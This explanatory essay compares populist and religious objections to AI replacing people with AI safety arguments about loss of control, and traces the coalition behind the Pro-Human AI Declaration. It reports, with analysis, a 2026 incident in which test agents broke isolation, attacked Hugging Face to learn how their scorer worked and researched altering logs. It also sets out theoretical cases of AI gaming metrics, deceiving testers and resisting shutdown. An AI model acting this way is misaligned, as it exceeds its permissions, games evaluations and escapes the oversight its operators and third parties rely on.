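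If the firm still has only 40 clients a week, it needs four people, and six lose their jobs. But if it passes on the saving and the lower price brings in 120 clients a week, it needs 480 hours of advice, or twelve people. The firm then hires two more people, even though the software does more than half of what the staff used to do. The number of jobs depends on how many new clients the lower price attracts, and this table shows how that changes as the software improves.

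| What the AI does | Human hours per return | Cost per return | Returns a week needed to employ ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | $300 | 40 |
| Enters the data | 4 | $140 | 100 |
| Enters the data and advises, and a person checks for half an hour | 0.5 | $50 | 800 |
| Everything | 0 | $35 | No number is enough |

In the third row, the price has fallen to a sixth of its original level, but the firm needs twenty times as many clients to keep all its workers, and the town may not have that many taxpayers.

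Of course, the staff might find work elsewhere. Economists reject the idea that an economy contains a fixed quantity of work, which they call the lump of labour fallacy. Clients who save $160 on a tax return will spend it on something else, and somebody has to produce whatever they buy. In 1900 roughly 40% of American workers were in farming. Today fewer than 2% are, and the others didn't stay unemployed. (The 32-hour week would be an example of the fallacy if its purpose were to share out a fixed amount of work. Sanders's staff mostly defend it as a way for people to enjoy the gains from higher productivity, which is a different argument.)

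This reply assumes that displaced workers can do something better or more cheaply than a machine. Farm labourers could move to car factories because a tractor couldn't assemble a car. Sanders's staff share Miller's doubt about that assumption and write that nobody can tell a factory worker to learn to code "if artificial labor also takes the coding job". If AI could do nearly every task, the client's $160 would mostly create more work for machines.

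Some economists answer that people would have jobs even then. Computing power would still be limited, its owners would use it where it earned most, and people would do the rest. That is probably right, but it guarantees only that there would be some work, not that the work would pay any particular wage. In the example, the software gives four hours' worth of advice for $15. A person offering the same advice could charge no more than $3.75 an hour, unless clients would pay extra for a human being. Some would, and in a very rich society that might support a lot of jobs, though nobody knows how many.

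### The evidence on young workers

So the theory allows almost any outcome, depending on what AI can do and how customers respond. The most closely watched evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payrolls that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated in August. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total. They then ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

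They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19% of young people's jobs.

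Two details suggest that AI is at least partly responsible. Employment has fallen mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and has been flat or risen where they use it to help with their own work. The gap also grew from 15% to 19% in about a year. This is mainly because firms hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed people, so the workers who lose out may never know which job they would have had.

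Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for how much education an occupation requires, part of it predates ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think many studies of this kind have confused the effects of AI with those of working from home. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do remotely, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach remotely, so firms that went remote had a reason to hire experienced people instead. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires, taken from résumés, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

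They estimated the effects of exposure to AI and to remote work separately, then together. In one of their main comparisons, a standard increase in AI exposure went with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers. This shrank to 0.41 points once they included remote work. The effect of remote work shrank less, from 1.69 to 1.42 points. They also found that firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 went on to hire fewer juniors than similar firms that hadn't.

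Other evidence supports them. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring started to decline about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

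Brynjolfsson and colleagues also accounted for remote work and still found a gap, so the two teams do disagree. One measured the number of young people in a job and the other measured the junior share of new hires, which might explain some of the disagreement. The data on hires also stop in 2025, so they can't explain a gap that was still widening in 2026. Remote work and AI aren't really competing explanations, because a job that can be done entirely from a laptop at home is also the kind that software can most easily take over. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* makes this argument, claiming that the pandemic broke junior jobs into routine pieces that machines could then handle.

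In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates this summer. Unemployment should have jumped if AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, because a new class was entering the market and more employers were using AI than ever. Fairlie and Wu used the government's monthly household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with those in the previous four summers, and with both older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points, but there was still no spike in 2026.

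This is good evidence against a sudden collapse. But it doesn't rule out the pattern in the payroll records, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a café counts as employed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* gives another reason for doubt. Unemployment has also risen among young people who didn't go to college, and they are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

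The effects are clearer in freelance work, where clients can quickly switch to a chatbot. AI has replaced some of this work and increased demand for other kinds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research showing that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

Together, the studies suggest that AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but nobody has managed to separate the size of its effect from that of remote work. AI has not so far replaced workers on a large scale.

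### What today's figures can't tell us

The effects may be small partly because most firms have hardly started using AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, as did 37% of those with at least 250 employees. Employ America's *Don’t Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* cites the bureau's figure of 3.7% for all businesses in September 2023. But some of the increase comes from a change in the survey question, which used to cover only AI used in producing goods and services and since November 2025 has covered any business function.

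Use is also shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 57% of firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer functions, such as sales. Adoption is higher among workers than among firms. About 41% of workers said in a November 2025 survey that they used generative AI for work (Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Many of them presumably use it to draft emails, a much more limited use of AI than Kodiak's self-driving trucks.

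Current figures are therefore a poor guide to the effects of systems that could do most of a job. The tax firm grew from ten people to twelve when software took over the data entry, but it would have needed no one if the software had learned to do everything. An economist studying only the first stage would have correctly found that automation was creating jobs. Stable employment in 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly, but it also fits the early stage of what Sanders fears. The young workers' gap widened from 15% to 19%, but it won't necessarily keep widening at the same rate.

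The measure of exposure may also become outdated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly rank occupations by ratings based on GPT-4, a model from 2023. If newer systems start to replace people in the "less exposed" jobs as well, employment will fall in both groups, and the gap between them could narrow even as job losses grow. No study has yet tested Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, since the five-year period it covers runs until 2030.

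### Would a basic income be enough?

Elon Musk has said that "probably none of us will have a job" and that AI and robotics will supply "any goods and services you want". If he is right, the obvious remedy is a basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to everybody. Yet Sanders's staff list nine remedies, and a basic income is not among them. The AFL-CIO asks for income support, but mainly to help people until they find another job.

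One objection is about status. The philosopher Michael Sandel argues that people want others to need what they contribute, and that a society denies them this if it treats them only as consumers. Researchers who visited the Austrian village of Marienthal in the early 1930s, after its textile mill closed, found that unemployed villagers borrowed fewer library books, despite having more free time, and walked more slowly. But the villagers were also very poor, and their society expected people to have jobs. Retired people on decent pensions mostly manage well. If everyone received the same payment and hardly anybody had a job, being without one might carry no shame, though people would still need something to do that mattered to others.

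Bargaining power is a harder problem, because people who live on a basic income instead of wages have no work to withhold. Supporters reply that a basic income would strengthen workers, because people who can afford to refuse a bad job can demand a better one. The socialist sociologist Erik Olin Wright compared it to a strike fund that never runs out. But a strike fund doesn't help people when nobody wants to hire them, which is when a basic income would matter most.

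The same situation would make much of Sanders's programme unworkable. A company with no employees would have nobody to give its 20% of stock to, and nobody to elect 45% of its board. His staff's proposals suit an economy in which AI makes workers more productive and the owners keep the gains, rather than one in which artificial labour takes the coding job too. That may be why he now wants to ban superintelligence as well as tax robots.

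Critics also object that people who live on a payment depend on whoever sets it. Wage earners depend on an employer, but changing employers is easier than changing governments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, with no work required. In 2016, when oil revenue had collapsed, the governor cut it by about half, even though the dividend is popular and supporters of basic income often cite it as proof that voters will protect such payments. Most Alaskans had wages to fall back on, unlike people who would live on such a payment.

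## How do these arguments differ from those of AI safety researchers?

AI safety researchers have worried more about a machine that nobody, including the state, could control than about who would set a basic income. Their central argument doesn't depend on anyone wanting to replace workers or looking down on ordinary people, and it would apply even if AI companies shared all their profits.

### The technical argument

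The argument begins with the claim that a very capable machine needn't have good goals. Bostrom (2012) calls this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and argues that almost any amount of it could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a machine could plan better than any person even if its only goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

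A common objection is that a truly intelligent mind would see that counting sand is pointless, or that killing is wrong. Bostrom replies that moral truths may well exist, but a machine could be an excellent planner without grasping them. Even a machine that did grasp them might not act on them, just as many clever fraudsters commit fraud knowing it is wrong. But the orthogonality thesis only concerns what is possible. It doesn't rule out developers building a superintelligence with good goals, so the argument still needs a reason to expect them to fail.

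Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it. The system ends up with whatever tendencies happened to produce the good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and their descendants inherited a taste for sweetness, which people now satisfy with sweeteners that contain hardly any energy.

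Suppose an electricity company trains a system to run its grid and rewards it whenever the number of recorded power cuts falls. A system that aimed to prevent power cuts would do well in training, but so would one that aimed for a low number in the records. The engineers might not be able to tell which they had until the system learned how to change the records. This is a good reason to think training can produce goals nobody intended, but it is much less clear how often that would happen or how bad the goals would be. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good result is extremely unlikely with present methods. More optimistic researchers expect training on human writing, with corrections along the way, to produce roughly decent systems.

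Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals would have similar intermediate aims. A machine with a goal for the future has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. For example, a machine meant to keep the number of recorded power cuts down can't do so once somebody has switched it off. It also has a reason to stop engineers from changing its goal, since it would then no longer work toward the old one. Money and computing power would also be worth acquiring, because they help with nearly any goal. Bostrom describes these as reasons rather than instincts, and points out that most people have good reasons to fill out their tax returns, but nobody would normally say they have a "drive" to do it.

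Bostrom mentions one exception, which is that an agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Another is a system whose task ends in ten minutes, which has little reason to plan for next year. This supports Aguirre's view that a program run for a single purpose is much safer than an autonomous agent.

If a system has a reason to avoid correction and is capable enough, it may succeed. It would have a reason to behave well while engineers were watching, so good behaviour in a test would be weak evidence of good goals. Once it could copy itself to other computers or persuade an employee to help it, the engineers might notice the problem too late. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that there would be no second attempt. Rocket engineers can study the wreckage and build another rocket, but people who had lost control of a superintelligence couldn't go back and train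 it differently.

Together, these claims make loss of control a serious possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further, concluding that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. For that to be true, developers would have to fail almost every time and learn too little from smaller failures. Many researchers who accept the rest of the argument doubt this.

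### What the evidence shows so far

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, describes growing evidence that AI systems have some of the abilities they would need to undermine human control. It says that some systems already use these limited abilities in certain scenarios, but that current capabilities are still insufficient for a loss of control. For that judgement it relies on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published about six months earlier, in February.

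Experts disagree so much about the risk partly because the tests are poor. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* scores existing evaluations by how validly they measure the relevant properties, and finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios. It attributes this result to the immaturity of the science and warns against concluding that the risk is low. That warning is fair, but the tests can't yet show that the risk is high either.

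The most striking evidence so far comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many found a way to communicate, and several hundred then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another safety group, Redwood Research, to investigate at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer marked their work, rather than to steal the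 answers. The test's makers had unintentionally included impossible tasks, which agents could pass only by cheating. Agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment but joined in anyway. Some also researched how to alter the records of their actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check those records.

"Motive" here means what the investigators inferred from the agents' written reasoning and actions, and it doesn't imply that the agents felt anything. The incident looks a lot like the power company example. The agents had an ordinary aim, a passing score, and in pursuing it they gathered information, recruited help and tried to hide what they had done. METR's account gives no sign that they attacked out of hostility to people or a wish to be free.

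METR reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. This fits the theory less well, since an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't obviously do that, so any conclusion about the agents' goals should be tentative. The incident also fell well short of loss of control as researchers define it, since the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended.

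METR also did not establish why training had produced agents that behave like this. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks that future investigators find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. It would be mildly reassuring if they traced the misbehaviour to one badly designed set of rewards. If similar behaviour kept returning after every fix, that would much better support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about training.

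Hawley or Sanders could read the same account and ask a different question, which is who gave OpenAI permission to run the test.

### The two arguments side by side

The replacement argument has many versions, and few of its supporters would accept every entry in the right-hand column. The table shows the closest these versions come to a shared position.

| | Technical argument | Replacement argument |
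|---|---|---|
| What do people fear? | Systems that nobody can correct or shut down, perhaps followed by extinction | The loss of human work, authority, relationships or standing, even to machines that behave well |
| What causes it? | Unintended goals from training, combined with great ability | Decisions by owners, employers and users to put machines in human roles |
| Is the claim empirical or moral? | Mostly empirical | Mostly moral, with empirical claims about jobs and power |
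| What evidence counts? | Tests of AI systems, incidents, research on training | Payrolls, contracts, what people have lost, and arguments about human worth |
| Who should judge? | Scientists and independent evaluators | Voters, workers, parents and churches |
| What would settle the objection? | A reliable method of alignment and a way to check that it has worked | Consent and a fair share of power and income; for some believers, nothing |
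| What is the remedy? | Research, testing, and a halt until systems are safe | Bargaining, shared ownership, jobs reserved for people, or a lasting prohibition |

The cause each side blames has a considerable effect on how it talks about AI. If every AI company were run by someone of good character, the populists would have no one to blame, but training would be no more reliable, so the safety researchers' concern would remain.

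The two sides also trust different people. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports that more than 100 independent experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations, guided the February survey. Many scientists find the survey unusually authoritative for this reason, while a populist might point out that no voter chose the experts. Each side has a point, but about a different question. A referendum can't reveal whether an AI system is hiding its abilities or whether a bridge will hold. But an engineer who knows that the bridge will hold has no special authority over whether the town should demolish forty houses to build it.

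### Three test cases

The two arguments often lead to the same conclusion, so it helps to imagine cases in which they don't.

Suppose one company builds a superintelligence that does exactly what its board wants, and nobody else can build another. The technical argument would not apply, because the standard definition of loss of control, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires systems to operate "outside of anyone's control", and the board controls this one. The replacement argument would still apply in full. The company could do most paid work more cheaply than the people now doing it, as Sanders fears, and workers and voters would have little leverage over it. A few people would also choose the values for everyone else, which is Pope Leo's complaint.

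Most safety researchers would also be alarmed by an obedient superintelligence. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a group of people might use AI systems to seize power and so disempower everyone else. Someone who worries about both this and AI escaping human control has two reasons to fear superintelligence, so the example of the obedient machine is much more useful for distinguishing the two arguments than for distinguishing the people who make them.

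Suppose that every country holds a referendum on building a superintelligence that nobody will be able to switch off. Scientists explain the danger honestly, and large majorities vote in favour because they hope the machine will cure their diseases. This doesn't affect the technical argument, because a vote doesn't change what the machine will do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people could similarly lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

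The referendum case is awkward for populists because they object that nobody asked the public, and here the public was asked. Bannon could still say that the voters had bound their grandchildren, who never agreed, and the outvoted minority could complain too. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued that nobody can give informed consent to a system whose behaviour even its makers can't explain or predict. This seems right if consent requires knowing roughly what will happen. But people agree to risky operations whose outcome no surgeon can predict, so populists have to explain why a whole society shouldn't be allowed to do the same.

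The referendum poses no such difficulty for religious critics. The evangelicals who signed the 2019 statement hold that people may not hand over responsibility for moral decisions, even if a majority votes to do so. Opponents of replacement who mainly object to the lack of consent would lose their best argument, while those who think human responsibility is a duty would object as strongly as before.

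In the last, much more ordinary case, a widower talks to a companion app every evening instead of ringing his sister. He gradually starts asking it which pension to choose, whether to see a doctor about a pain and what to think about the news. The app is no cleverer than today's chatbots, it can't escape, and he could delete it in seconds, so the argument of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't apply to it. But he is losing his relationship with his sister and getting less practice at making up his own mind.

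The widower chose the app and likes it, so an appeal to consent doesn't help him much. A critic has to argue that friendship and judgement are worth having even for someone who prefers a substitute. That argument is closer to John Paul II's view of work than to Bannon's view of democracy. It also depends on the widower's circumstances. If his sister is dead and he would otherwise talk to nobody, the app may have replaced very little.

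Safety experts have considered such cases. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the February survey lists effects on the job market and threats to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI. It treats loss of control separately, so a government relying on the survey would have scientific support for acting on the widower's app, but not for treating it as a step toward a machine takeover.

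The October 2025 statement requires both safety and public buy-in, and the imaginary cases show why its supporters need both conditions. The company's obedient machine might meet the safety condition but would probably lack public buy-in. The machine that people approved by referendum has buy-in but isn't safe. Either argument is therefore enough to reject a machine, and someone who accepts only one of them can still sign the statement.

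The word "controllably" in the statement doesn't specify who should have control. The obedient machine meets the safety condition if the word means control by the developer, but if it means control by the public, the machine fails that condition as well, and the condition then covers much of what the populists care about.

### When replacement causes loss of control

In the technical argument, a machine escapes human control because of its goals, while in the replacement argument, people lose their place because of other people's decisions. But Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that such decisions could also add up to a loss of control, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They define the danger as a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as machines become better or cheaper than people in almost every role.

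Kulveit and his co-authors argue that institutions serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and until recently any book or song needed a human author. If a government treats its citizens too badly, they will work less, leave or refuse to carry out its orders. Kulveit and his co-authors think this pressure has done much more to keep institutions decent than people realize, and that it will disappear as AI takes over the work.

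People would lose their wages, and then their part in economic decisions as AI systems increasingly decided what to buy and where to invest. The state could draw most of its revenue from AI companies and rely on automated officials and police, so it would have less to fear from its citizens. AI systems would produce most of what people read and watch, and so shape their ideas about AI. Each of these changes would make the others harder to resist. Workers without wages can't fund a political campaign, a government that doesn't need them has little reason to protect their income, and media produced mostly by AI might persuade them that these changes are progress.

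An example from insurance shows how this could happen without a plot. Suppose one company lets AI settle claims in seconds while another pays people to read them. Customers mostly prefer the quick, cheap insurer, and after a few years the careful one has to copy its rival or close. The regulator then faces millions of automated decisions and buys an AI system to check them. Nobody has decided that people should stop judging claims, and every system has done what its operator asked. But if the rules turn out to be unfair, hardly anyone understands them well enough to say why, and any insurer that goes back to human staff will lose money.

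If that pattern spread to banks, courts and armies, the replacement of authority and the loss of control would be the same event. *The Singapore Consensus* allows for this by defining loss of control to include "passively ceding control" as well as cases in which AI systems actively undermine it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) brings the two arguments even closer. It describes a pathway in which widespread use of AI displaces people from paid work, which can lead to a loss of human autonomy and eventually leave people unable to afford what they need to live. This harm is unintentional and comes from many systems at once, so engineers could not prevent it by repairing a single model. Much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and from meeting people's needs. The AFL-CIO and Sanders ask for much the same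 things, though the AFL-CIO does not present its collective bargaining programme as a defence against human disempowerment.

### Would anyone stay in charge?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, raises a serious objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, wages may disappear, but the profits will still go to human shareholders, and the state can tax the income the machines generate. People with money will also decide what culture sells, even if machines produce it.

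Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would lose control. If researchers had solved alignment, these people could ask honest and superhumanly competent AI advisers whether they were about to lose their power. They are also few enough to make an agreement, and would have every reason to keep it. He concludes that replacement without misalignment could concentrate power among very few people, but would be unlikely to disempower everyone. His rough guess is that, if alignment had been solved, all humans losing power would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

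Defenders of the theory reply that someone can hold power formally without holding it in practice. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. In the same way, an AI system that loyally served the Treasury might serve the institution and not the person nominally in charge of it. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. Someone with a job can rebuild stolen savings from her wages, which someone who lives entirely on investments can't do.

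The example of the King partly counts against the argument it is meant to support, because English kings lost power abruptly enough to notice. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his, and Parliament executed him. This suggests that powerful people who are about to lose control will see it coming and resist. On the other hand, later kings gave up what remained more or less peacefully, once it was clear that resistance wouldn't work.

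One participant in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suspects that the disagreement comes down to whether people would keep their influence if everyone had an AI system that reliably represented their interests. He thinks such systems would help a lot, and that Kulveit and his co-authors probably think people would lose influence anyway. A system like this could tell a laid-off carpenter what she was losing and manage any investments she had, but it couldn't give her bargaining power. The answer therefore depends mainly on how widely people own the machines, which alignment research can't determine.

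Davidson also challenges the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He thinks that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to give control to an aligned AI that would use it better. The moral difference is that he judges a decision mainly by whether it turns out well for people. For Leo or Hawley, making the decision is part of what makes someone a responsible adult or a free citizen, and a better result from a machine wouldn't fully make up for losing that.

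Davidson's strongest objection may be that a slow process leaves time to respond. A sudden escape might give people no warning, but if institutions drifted away from human interests over many years, researchers could study the problem and governments could act on it. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, goes further in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objecting that Kulveit and his co-authors describe a society that slides toward catastrophe almost without opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. He points to the screenwriters' strike, hunger strikes against AI companies and attempts to sabotage training data as signs that people are already resisting, but concedes that the protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

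Jedlička is surely right that some people will resist. He also expects countries to diverge, and thinks the European Union's protections for workers may help it absorb job losses with less conflict. But resistance becomes less effective as AI improves. A screenwriters' strike would achieve nothing once AI could write every script, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect a state with AI-equipped security forces to be able to hold off a revolt. If they are right, the resistance Jedlička expects has to come early, while most people still have jobs and can't yet see how much they stand to lose.

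After making these objections, Davidson builds the best case he can for the theory and finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several competing blocs. Their systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. People who give their AI systems more freedom get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing this, including successionism. They choose systems that flatter them over ones that tell them the truth. The minority who object either fall behind or gradually change their minds. Succession in this scenario would be voluntary, as Sutton insisted it should be, at least in the sense that nobody was forced to accept it.

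Davidson presents that story as possible, not probable. Even if his objection succeeds completely, he has shown only that some people would probably stay in charge, and he accepts that they might be a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. Knowing that people would stay in charge matters a great deal to someone who mainly fears human extinction, but it gives populists very little comfort, because Hawley and Sanders are warning about almost exactly the world he thinks is more likely.

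### Where each side borrows from the other

The technical argument for stopping superintelligence also needs the moral premise that it would be bad for humanity to lose control or die out. Its supporters often leave this premise unstated because hardly anyone disputes it. But Sutton could accept every claim about unintended goals and loss of control and still welcome the result, as long as the machines were worthy successors. The premise expresses the same belief in the worth of human beings that Hawley and Leo start from.

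Even if researchers agreed that a particular system had a 1% chance of killing everyone and a good chance of curing most cancers, they would still face the moral question of whether anyone may take that gamble with other people's lives. Someone with terminal cancer might reasonably answer differently from a healthy parent of small children. Several safety researchers, including Aguirre and Bengio, therefore argue from consent as well as from danger. When the 2025 statement came out, Bengio wrote that the public needed much more say in decisions about the future.

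Populists rely on technical claims more than their speeches suggest. The Trump allies who wrote to him in May 2026 asked for experts to test frontier systems, and Miller's case for a halt includes an estimate that superintelligence would probably doom humanity. Hawley's predictions about truckers are empirical and could be wrong. Anyone who asks for government testing also has to trust scientists to design the tests and explain the results, which is awkward for a movement that objects to "unelected elites".

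The Hugging Face investigation suggests that scientists need some of what the populists are asking for. METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. METR discloses that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The investigators had access because OpenAI allowed it. A law that gave them a right to access would answer part of Bannon's question about who decides, and it would also produce better evidence about whether AI systems are slipping out of control.

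## How did populists, churches and AI safety groups come to campaign together?

The Future of Life Institute did more than anyone else to bring these groups together. It worked mostly with scientists and technology companies in its first decade, then in 2025 began to win allies with a following among voters. Its staff gave the evangelicals' letter to journalists that May, and by October Bannon and Beck, who both have large conservative audiences, had signed its statement on superintelligence. The institute employs Brian Boyd, a moral theologian, to work with American faith groups and Wes McEnany to work with unions. Will Jones, who leads its religious engagement, calls religious communities "influential avenues for change" on the institute's event page *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

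The populists had their own reasons to listen. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, they were already quarrelling with Trump's Silicon Valley supporters over skilled immigration and other issues.

### The New Orleans meeting

In January 2026 the institute gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, where church leaders and conservative academics were sitting next to union representatives. The event page lists people from the conservative Heritage Foundation and from the American Civil Liberties Union, along with Nate Soares and Joe Allen, though some of them may not have come. Max Tegmark had already tried out the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan, and had invited Allen to that one too. Randi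 Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, couldn't attend the New Orleans meeting but helped with the drafting after months of conversations with Tegmark.

The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that it deliberately left companies out this time because their money and size usually let them dominate such events. The institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, had produced 23 much more hopeful principles for AI research, whose supporters included Altman and Musk.

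The guests agreed quickly, and at least 94% of them approved each principle. Their agreement is less surprising because the institute chose the guests and left out the people most likely to object. It is still notable, since the guests disagreed about most other political questions.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. Its preamble describes a "race to replace" people, first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", then in most jobs and in decision-making, and adds that an influential fringe wants to replace humanity. The event page labels the preamble as the institute's draft, so the slogan that now unites the coalition came from an AI safety group rather than from the populists or the churches.

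The 33 principles come under five headings: human control, concentrated power, human experience, liberty, and companies' responsibility. They repeat the October statement's conditions for superintelligence almost word for word. They also require an off-switch for powerful systems and rule out designs that let a system copy itself or resist being shut down. Companies would have to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thinking, and label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. Executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused catastrophic harm.

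Some of the wording lets people sign for incompatible reasons. One principle denies AI systems legal personhood and says nobody should design them "such that they deserve personhood". A philosopher who thinks machines might become conscious can accept this as a warning, while a Southern Baptist can accept it even if he thinks designing a machine that deserves personhood is impossible.

The principles offer workers much less than the preamble might suggest. They require broadly shared prosperity and democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work, but none mentions wages, unions or keeping a job. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute supported "the spirit" of the principles and added its own statement, in which it called work "an essential element of human dignity", asked for stronger bargaining rights, and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. Early reports named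 the AFL-CIO itself as a signatory, but the Tech Institute is a separate body, and The Verge, which published Nguyen's article, later issued a correction.

Other backers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America and Johnnie Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders. According to its website, the declaration now has the support of more than 900 individuals and 313 organizations. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has also signed, although the industry was kept out of the drafting.

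Supporters describe the same text very differently to their own audiences. In Hardin (2026), *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, Michael Toscano accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". The campaign group Ekō doesn't mention transhumanism in its petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, and instead accuses Musk and Altman of infiltrating the government to "rake in the profits".

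The institute's own advertising is milder. It planned to spend up to $8 million on a campaign called Protect What's Human, starting in five states. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human': Activists in $8m advertising blitz against AI*, describes one advertisement about whether children will still grow up with the friends, coaches and first dates that shaped their parents, and another that begins "our hands built America". The institute works on extinction risk, but it is campaigning mainly about childhood and work, presumably because far more people worry about those.

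### The campaign groups and their money

Humans First began in March 2026 as a non-partisan group, with one organizer for conservatives and another for progressives. At first it mainly asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from large AI companies and their investors. In April it became a purely conservative group chaired by Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who had campaigned for Trump. She also helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but took no part in the attack. The group has since turned to protests against data centres.

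PauseAI wants to halt the development of advanced AI and relies on local volunteers. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum* reported that it had grown from five active city groups in 2025 to 30. A rock bassist and his wife, who teaches elementary school band, started the Boise group after he found AI making songs out of copyrighted music. His complaint has little to do with human extinction, but PauseAI gave him a campaign to join. The Boise group had ten volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition.

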